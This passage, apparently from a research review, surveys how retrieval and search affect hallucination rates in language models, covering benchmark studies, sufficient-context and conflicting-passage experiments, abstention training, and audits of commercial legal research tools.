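Search improved every model's score on finding list entries, by 25 points on average, but made no difference to the average exam score. Thomas and colleagues suggest that search adds little when a question requires reasoning about options already in the prompt. They also note that the official code is sold in print and electronic editions rather than published openly, which may matter as well. A search could find a substance's entry on many websites without finding the rule needed to answer an exam question.

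The gains also varied between products. Gemini and Claude started from similar scores on list entries, but Gemini gained 20 points and Claude 6. Claude's exam score fell by 7 points, which the paper doesn't explain. Each model answered each question once, so some of these differences may be random.

Thomas and colleagues gave no credit for both wrong answers and refusals, so the scores can't show whether search reduced false answers. The effect of model size is also unclear, because all three models tested with search were their providers' small models. With search, GPT-5.4 Mini did about as well on list entries as the larger GPT-5.5 did closed-book with reasoning turned on (81% to 83%), but the study didn't test GPT-5.5 with search.

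### Cancer questions with three sources of information

In medicine, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, 2025) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 62 questions in Japanese. The models answered from memory, from Google results, or from the cancer information website of Japan's National Cancer Center. Half of the questions were on topics the website covers. The researchers instructed the models to say so if they didn't know the answer.

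A hallucination here was an answer that contained an invented name, incorrect information, or a claim without medical evidence that could cause harm. About two thirds of the hallucinations were plainly false, and the rest were confident statements that lacked evidence. The table gives numbers of answers, with 31 questions in each half:

| Source | Model | Covered: answered | Covered: hallucinated | Not covered: answered | Not covered: hallucinated |
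|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| Memory only | GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |
| Google | GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Google | GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Cancer website | GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Cancer website | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | – |

On topics that the website covers, both kinds of retrieval clearly reduced hallucinations, even counting only the questions the models answered. With Google, GPT-3.5 answered nearly as many questions as it did without retrieval and hallucinated in 3 answers instead of 15.

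On the other topics, Google results did not make an answer less likely to contain a hallucination. GPT-4 hallucinated in 6 of the 16 answers it gave with Google (38%) and 11 of the 31 it gave without it (35%). It gave fewer hallucinated answers with Google only because it declined 15 questions. GPT-3.5 declined 9 questions with Google and still gave 11 hallucinated answers, compared with 10 from memory. Nishisako and colleagues report lower rates with Google, 19% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5, because they divide by all 31 questions, including those the model declined.

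These questions came from a public question-and-answer site, and many may have no well-supported answer. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both models with Google named turkey tail, as did GPT-4 from memory. Nishisako and colleagues did not check the pages that Google returned, but suspect that some contained unproven claims. If so, the retrieved text may have supported some of these false answers, and a test for claims unsupported by that text would have missed them.

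Using the website made the chatbots safer but less useful. Both models declined every question on topics the website did not cover, as instructed, but GPT-4 also declined 9 of the 31 questions on topics it did cover. The models are old and the numbers are small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) also reports that internet search reduced hallucination rates on a medical benchmark, and that general-purpose models did surprisingly well.

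### False claims in long answers

For long answers, OpenAI counted claims instead of whole answers when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Two of its charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, cover the same three tests. The two LongFact tests ask for long answers about concepts and about objects such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims for gpt-5-thinking and for o3, the model it succeeded according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*:

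| Test | gpt-5-thinking, off | gpt-5-thinking, on | o3, off | o3, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| FActScore | 3.7 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |

Browsing lowered the rate in every test. It helped most on biographies, where it cut the rate by about three quarters in both models, possibly because the people are too obscure for a model to remember well but have a web page that a search can find.

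The choice of model mattered at least as much as browsing. On each test, gpt-5-thinking without browsing had a lower error rate than o3 with browsing. Browsing also lowered the rate by far fewer percentage points in gpt-5-thinking, which had fewer errors to remove.

The charts don't show how many claims the answers contained or how often the models declined to answer. If browsing doubles the number of claims in an answer and halves the error rate, the reader still gets the same number of false claims.

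These tests also seem easier than the questions people ask in practice. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The chart covers only answers with browsing enabled, so it doesn't show how much browsing helped.

### Claims that their citations do not support

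In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured unsupported claims instead of false ones and found far higher rates. They collected 950 questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. The legal questions came mostly from an audit of legal research tools. After each opening question, another language model wrote two follow-ups, so each conversation had three answers. The prompts required a citation for factual claims.

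Outside programming, the researchers took five claims from each answer and had an automated judge look up each claim's cited source, including the full text where possible. A claim counted as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. In programming, a whole response counted as hallucinated if it invented a software package, function or option.

Fan and colleagues ran two of their models both with and without search. The figures are percentages of claims, or of responses for programming:

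| Model | Search | Law | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and lowered it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus on programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance, given about 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming responses per setting.

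The closed-book rates are high partly because the models had to cite sources from memory. If a model correctly writes that Boland was born in Dublin but cites a biography that doesn't exist, the claim counts as hallucinated. Even GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access, according to a researcher in a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking hallucinated in 64.8% of cases closed-book, compared with 1.1% to 3.7% of claims in OpenAI's tests. HalluHard's questions are harder, but its standard is also different. The improvement with search therefore shows that more claims had a source to back them, but it doesn't show how many fewer were false.

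Abstentions do not count for or against a model in the three domains where the judge checked claims, because they contain no claims to check.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how many references were wrong. Subtracting these from all hallucinated claims leaves the claims whose reference was sound but did not support them:

| Model | Search | All hallucinated claims | Wrong reference | Sound reference, unsupported content |
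|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Fan and colleagues report higher figures for unsupported content (73.8% and 51.6% for GPT-5.2, and 83.9% and 29.5% for Opus) because they include claims that also had a wrong reference.

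Search removed most of the wrong references in both models. In GPT-5.2, however, the share of all claims that had a sound reference but unsupported content hardly changed, partly because search gave more claims a sound reference. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% in GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% in Opus.

A reader who only checks that the cited paper exists would therefore miss most of the hallucinations that remain with search. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the models' inability to open PDFs from the links they retrieved, which meant a model might see a paper's title and summary and fill in the details. Claude Opus cited encyclopedias and similar pages more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Opus may have done better partly because its sources were easier for both the model and the judge to read. The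 judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about content in a check of about 120 claims from research questions.

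## Experiments that vary the quality of the retrieved text

Search helps some models far more than others, partly because the quality of the text it returns varies by question. To measure the effect of the text, researchers give the same model different passages. A model asked where Boland was born might get the Dublin passage, a passage about her teaching career that doesn't mention her birthplace, or the false Cork passage.

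### What counts as sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, give sufficient context a precise definition for a question Q and retrieved text C:

C is sufficient for Q if there is some answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C

A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so the Cork passage counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues allow false answers because a working system has to apply the test before anyone knows the right answer.

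Text can be sufficient even if the model has to combine facts from it, but not if the model has to invent links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace, unless the text adds that all her children were born there too. Text that leaves several answers open is also insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because Paris could be the city in France or the one in Texas. A further sentence about Ali's train journey from Paris to Marseille would show that Ali lives in France.

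Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-and-text pairs by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example but not the right answers, matched 93% of the labels. Labelling the pairs by whether the text contained the right answer matched only 81%.

They then had Gemini label three larger sets of questions. FreshQA (452 questions) covers facts that change over time and comes with hand-picked web pages. The questions in Musique and HotpotQA (500 each) often require several facts. Gemini labeled the text sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions and about 45% of the questions in each of the other two sets.

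### Accuracy with sufficient and insufficient text

Four models from 2024 answered these questions, and a language model compared their answers with an answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | FreshQA: sufficient | FreshQA: insufficient | Musique: sufficient | Musique: insufficient | HotpotQA: sufficient | HotpotQA: insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 | 41.2 | 83.4 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 49.4 |
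| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 44.1 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 | 33.3 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 37.9 |

Accuracy was higher with sufficient text in every case. However, the two columns for each dataset cover different questions, and the questions for which a search finds too little text are probably harder to begin with.

The three larger models often answered correctly from insufficient text. Memory explains part of this, since GPT-4o answered 48% of HotpotQA questions correctly from memory alone. Some questions also need only a yes or a no, which a model can guess. Sometimes the models combined the text with memory. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, which the model had to remember.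 The answer is true but not fully supported by the text, so a strict faithfulness check would flag it.

For the 115 hand-labelled pairs, Joren and colleagues also report wrong answers and abstentions. The figures are percentages of 63 questions with sufficient text and 52 without:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
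|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

Claude wrongly answered 3% of the questions with sufficient text and 37% of those with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues conclude that models with insufficient text tend to answer wrongly more often than they abstain, but on these questions every model abstained more often than it was wrong.

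### Whether insufficient text turns abstentions into errors

A model that answers wrongly from insufficient text might also have answered wrongly from memory alone. Showing that the text did harm requires knowing how the model would have answered without it.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the researchers behind *Sufficient Context*, report in their summary *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text. The first figure covers all questions and the second only those with insufficient text, so the insufficient text may not account for the whole 56-point gap.

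The figures still give a lower limit for the rise in Gemma's error rate on questions with insufficient text. Rashtchian and Juan don't name the dataset, but if it is Musique, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient text. Even if all of Gemma's closed-book errors fell on those questions, it would have got only 10.2 / 55.4 = 18% of them wrong, so the error rate rose by at least 48 percentage points, to 66%. If the dataset is FreshQA, the same calculation gives a rise of at least 21 points. It can't be HotpotQA, because Gemma got 38% of the questions with insufficient text right in that dataset, which leaves less than 66% for errors. Most of the new errors probably replaced abstentions, since Gemma seldom knew the answers.

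The prompt may have contributed. The published prompt for answering from search results calls for an accurate answer that ends with "The answer is:" and doesn't include "I don't know" as an option. In Yeh and Li's experiments, which used a different prompt, the newer Gemma3-27B mostly abstained when its document lacked the answer.

The evidence is weaker for the larger models. Joren and colleagues report that retrieval reduced abstentions from 100% of questions to 19% for Gemini, from 84% to 52% for Claude and from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. They say Gemini's 100% is for FreshQA. But with retrieval, Claude and GPT-4o answered about 64% and 79% of FreshQA correctly, so they can't also have abstained on 52% and 31% of it. The figures either mix datasets or contain an error. They also don't show how many of the lost abstentions became errors rather than correct answers.

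The first version of *Sufficient Context* (2024) has a cleaner comparison for two small models. The prompts with and without retrieval both told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and the questions were the same. The figures are percentages:

| Model and dataset | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: wrong | Closed-book: abstained | Retrieval: correct | Retrieval: wrong | Retrieval: abstained |
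|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Musique | 2.8 | 20.8 | 76.4 | 19.6 | 26.8 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 18.8 | 24.2 | 57.0 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 40.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Musique | 6.6 | 63.6 | 29.8 | 28.8 | 59.4 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 32.0 | 60.4 | 7.6 | 46.6 | 44.2 | 9.2 |

Retrieval increased wrong answers in only one of the four cases, Llama on Musique. Wrong answers rose by 6 points there, correct answers rose by 17, and abstentions fell by 23. These totals combine sufficient and insufficient text, so the benefit of sufficient text could hide harm from insufficient text. Insufficient text clearly led Gemma 2 to answer wrongly where it would otherwise mostly have declined, but nobody has measured the size of this effect question by question in the larger models.

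### Distracting passages

Some insufficient passages mislead models much more than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by giving a model one passage that lacked the answer and telling it to output "NO-RESPONSE" in that case. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

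If a model outputs "NO-RESPONSE" with probability 0.95 for the tide passage and 0.30 for the teaching passage (invented figures), the passages' distracting effects are 0.05 and 0.70.

The score can rise even when the passage didn't mislead the model, because a model that remembers "Dublin" may answer from memory despite the instruction. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this affects all passages for the same question equally, so the ranking of those passages still holds.

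They then placed a distracting passage next to one that contained the answer, using questions from Natural Questions. With the right passage alone, Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1% correctly. Adding a weak distractor (an effect below 0.2) reduced this to 80.1%, and adding a hard one (above 0.8) reduced it to 75.2%. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points. The scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

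In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but only to reject it as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B copied that title from the distractor as its answer, which was both false and unsupported.

Better search makes the wrong passages it still returns more harmful. Among passages without the answer, those that the search ranked higher were more distracting, and adding a reranking step made the top five even more distracting. A passage that the ranking model wrongly places near the top tends to mislead the answering model too. Reranking can still be worthwhile because it also moves passages with the answer up the list, which this measurement doesn't count.

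### Passages that contradict the model's memory

A false passage is a different problem because it does contain an answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, using models that are now old, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They recorded each model's closed-book answer and its explanation. Then they changed the answer and had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting the new one. They kept only cases in which the model repeated its original answer when shown its own explanation, which they took as a sign that the memory was firm.

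Earlier researchers had swapped names in a text, which produced sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", with "London" in place of "Washington D.C." Models mostly kept their remembered answers when given such text, but changed them far more often when given coherent passages. On PopQA questions with two coherent passages that contradicted the remembered answer, ChatGPT kept that answer 4% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time, not counting replies of "uncertain". When one passage supported the remembered answer and one contradicted it, the figures rose to 43% and 65%. Llama-2-7B kept its remembered answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

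Only some of the remembered answers were wrong, so resisting the passage was not always a mistake. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated cases where the model's memory was right from cases where the document was right. They altered the answers in documents for 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and birthplaces, and gave the questions and documents to six models, also from 2024 or earlier. When memory was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and memory wrong, both followed the document 90% of the time.

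Models followed a false value in a retrieved document less often the further it was from the truth. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. Models are thus most likely to accept small errors, which can still be dangerous in a drug dose.

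The model also followed the document less often when it was more confident in its closed-book answer. A probability 10 percentage points higher corresponded to a drop of 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Adding four similar documents made GPT-4o follow the false one less often (38% of the time, down from 58%), but it also followed correct documents slightly less often.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions, putting one false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the questions are obscure, so the models may not have known the correct answers. But on the third of the questions about the best-known subjects, four of the five models still followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time.

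These rates don't show that newer models are more gullible than GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues used longer documents and included absurd values, while a bare sentence followed by a question looks like a reading exercise. Two variations support that explanation:

- When the model had already given its own answer and then saw the sentence introduced as a new source that disagreed, the rate fell to 85% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5.
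- When the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

Such an instruction may not be enough when the false passage is plausible. *Task Matters* (Jeripity Venkata, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that require the model's own knowledge dropped from 89% to 34% when the prompt contained a highly plausible conflicting passage.

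*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages are least persuasive on facts that change over time or are disputed. A model could therefore keep repeating an outdated answer, even though changing facts are one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

### Supported but false answers

A faithfulness score measures only whether the passage supports the answer. If the passage wrongly gives "Cork", the false answer "Cork" is scored as faithful and the true answer "Dublin" as a hallucination.

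The results from Wu and colleagues show how far this can distort a comparison of models. The table covers questions where the model's closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong:

| Model | Followed the document (supported, false) | Kept its own answer (unsupported, true) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
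| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |

GPT-3.5 would score highest on faithfulness and Claude Opus lowest, although Opus gave more than twice as many correct answers. Checking for sufficient context would not help, because the altered documents contain a plausible answer.

Catching these errors requires a second source of information, such as the model's memory. Wu and colleagues compared the average token probability of the model's answer from memory with that of its answer from the document. Because answers from a document nearly always have high probabilities, they converted each average to a percentile and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. It wrongly followed the document about a third as often as before, but wrongly rejected a correct document four times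 as often.

That trade-off looks good partly because the benchmark gives equal weight to wrong documents and wrong memories. By these figures, the correction helps on balance only if the document, rather than the model's memory, is wrong in more than about a quarter of the conflicts. Documents retrieved from reliable sources might be wrong less often than that.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models answer when they should abstain partly because most benchmarks penalise an error no more than an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so a model optimised for such tests should guess whenever p is above zero. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine scored answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses graded scores but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

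Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues make the same case against accuracy-based scoring in a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Training can add to this incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on those ratings learn to sound confident.

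Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, an error costs 9 points. A model that is 60% sure of "Dublin" expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points and should abstain. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer.

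The 2025 paper shows what the scoring rewards, but it doesn't test whether models trained under different scoring rules guess less. The incentive to guess is the same with or without a passage, so it can't by itself explain why Gemma guessed more when given insufficient text. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text makes a model more confident, which would fit the earlier finding that irrelevant passages can raise stated confidence.

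### Telling or training a model to abstain

The simplest response to poor retrieved text is to tell the model to decline when it is unsure. This has a limited effect on some models. Mistral-7B still answered 59% of Musique questions wrongly when told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. Other models decline too often, such as one in *In RAG We Trust?* that declined every question when its passages were off-topic.

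Joren and colleagues also tried training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 2,000 examples with retrieved text and, in some versions, replaced the right answer with "I don't know" in a fifth of them. The Musique results, in percentages, come from the first version of the paper:

| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Mistral: correct | Mistral: wrong | Mistral: abstained |
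|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 26.8 | 53.6 | 28.8 | 59.4 | 11.8 |
| Right answers only | 29.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 68.6 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for a random fifth | 26.8 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 23.0 | 75.8 | 1.2 |
| "I don't know" for a fifth, all with insufficient text | 25.0 | 36.2 | 38.8 | 23.0 | 74.8 | 2.2 |

Training on correct answers alone made both Llama and Mistral guess more. Training Llama to say "I don't know" when the text was insufficient raised its abstentions by 7.4 percentage points compared with training on correct answers alone. Its correct answers fell by 4.2 points and its wrong answers by only 3.2. Mistral hardly learned to abstain and gave more wrong answers.

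Training was unstable, so Joren and colleagues saved each model at two points and kept the version that gave the most correct answers. This rule worked against abstention because it gives no credit for abstaining, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

Training for refusal can work better, as it did when Ridder and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B. Their facts were too recent to be in the model's original training data, so it could learn the simple rule of answering only if the passage contains the answer. That rule is often wrong on Musique and HotpotQA, because models can answer some of the questions from memory.

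Amiraz and colleagues trained models to give the right answer even when the retrieved passages didn't help. Half of the training prompts contained only distracting passages. On Natural Questions prompts without a relevant passage, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 13% to 32%. This training teaches a model to fall back on memory, which produces more correct answers but also encourages it to answer without support. The results don't show how many of the remaining 68% were wrong answers and how many were abstentions.

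Another option is to leave the model unchanged and let a separate rule decide whether to show its answer. Always abstaining when the text is insufficient would be too strict. On Musique, it would discard nearly half of GPT-4o's correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label s (1 or 0) with the model's own estimate of its confidence:

risk of a wrong answer = σ(a × confidence + b × s + c)

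They fit the weights a, b and c to labelled answers, and σ again maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a = −4, b = −1.5 and c = 3 (invented values), and the system declines above a risk of 0.3. When the model is 90% confident, the risk is 0.11 with sufficient text, so the system answers, and 0.35 with insufficient text, so it declines. If the model were 100% confident, the risk with insufficient text would be 0.27 and the system would answer.

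This rule was usually more accurate than one based on confidence alone for the same share of questions answered. The gain was over 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only its safest questions, and over 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of them. There was no gain for Gemma on Musique. Whoever sets the threshold chooses how many questions to leave unanswered, including some the model would have answered correctly.

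A system can also search again instead of declining. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, June 2026) describes a Google system that breaks a question into parts and keeps searching until it has sufficient context. This should help with the passage about Boland's teaching career. But if the search returned the Cork passage, a system that checked only for sufficiency could stop there.

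## Audits of deployed systems that use retrieval

Researchers running an experiment decide which passage the model gets, but in a commercial product the company makes that choice and rarely explains it. An auditor can only ask questions as a customer would, grade the answers and check the citations. This can uncover errors that people meet in real use, including false statements that seem reliable because they have a citation. It seldom shows whether the same model would have done better or worse without retrieval.

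### Testing legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three products that answer lawyers' questions from databases of legal documents: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later select the ones that produced errors:

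| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Questions from bar exams |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |

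GPT-4 answered the same questions closed-book. All the tests took place between March and May 2024.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support a key claim. Applied to Boland's birthplace, the scheme would work like this:

- "Dublin", citing a biography that names Dublin, is accurate.
- "Dublin" without a citation is incomplete, and so is a refusal.
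- "Dublin", citing a book about tides, is a hallucination.
- "Cork" is a hallucination with any citation or none.

The source also has to be current law. If a tool accurately repeats a retrieved judgment that a higher court has since overruled, a faithfulness detector would pass the answer, but Magesh and colleagues would count it as a hallucination.

They graded the answers by hand, using their own legal expertise. Another grader, who had seen only the written criteria, relabelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 85% of them.

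### Fewer hallucinations or fewer answers

The table gives percentages. The last column follows from the others, and GPT-4's rate comes from a chart in the study that LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reproduces:

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
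| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |
| GPT-4, closed-book | – | – | 43 | At least 43 |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Practical Law all hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4. But when Westlaw and Practical Law gave a complete answer, it was about as likely to contain a hallucination as one from GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues found that their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Practical Law's overall rate was low mainly because it so often gave no usable answer. Only Lexis+ AI clearly did better than GPT-4 on the questions it answered.

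This comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, but it probably uses a different version and certainly has different instructions. The researchers told the closed-book GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages abstention. They also told it to cite cases, which it had to do from memory, as the closed-book models in HalluHard did. Both instructions probably raised its hallucination rate.

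### Where the legal tools went wrong

The products list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and infer likely causes of each error. An error could have more than one cause. In Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations and reasoning errors contributed to 28%. In Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%.

Poor retrieval contributed to roughly 15 wrong answers from each product, while reasoning errors contributed to about 10 from Lexis+ AI and 40 from Westlaw. Westlaw's higher hallucination rate therefore came mostly from reasoning errors rather than poor retrieval.

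Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but in the cited passage the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's publisher. In another answer, the tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which is legally impossible. In a retrieval failure, by contrast, Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" by relying on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term.

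A real citation can also mislead. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned *Luther v. Locke*. The case exists, but another judge wrote the opinion. The search may have matched the name "Luther" and the word "judge".

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for error. If Westlaw had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 1 − 0.79^(350/219) = 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. The actual figure was 44%, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI, so by this rough calculation length explains a little under half of the gap.

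### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Practical Law. Critics objected that Practical Law searches a collection of guides and templates and is not meant for general legal research, according to the legal technology news site LawNext (2024). The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

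LexisNexis said that its own analysis had found a much lower rate and that it had released an improved version in late April, after the test. It also stood by its advertising, saying that "linked" means a user can open the cited document. The citation to *Luther v. Locke* meets that definition. A Thomson Reuters executive had said earlier that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but was referring to invented cases and statutes. The companies could be right about invented citations even if a third of answers contained some other error.

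Thomson Reuters responded to the Westlaw results by saying that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real customer questions, with two lawyers grading each answer. It suggested that the study included kinds of question that customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard and that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. But trick questions do not explain the high hallucination rates, because the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and rates remained high on general legal research. Thomson Reuters' figure is hard to assess because the company has not published its test.

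Dahn (2024) later replied on behalf of Thomson Reuters in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, arguing that a wrong reference in a correct answer does little damage because lawyers read the cases they cite and will notice the error. Dahn adds that every answer would need checking even if only 1% contained errors.

This defence is weaker when there is no citation to check. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the product removes citations to cases flagged as bad law but leaves the sentences that rely on them. If so, users would find it hardest to trace the claims that are most likely to be wrong.

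### Later evidence on legal tools

According to LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?*, LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August. The rates from 2024 may therefore not apply to the products lawyers use now.

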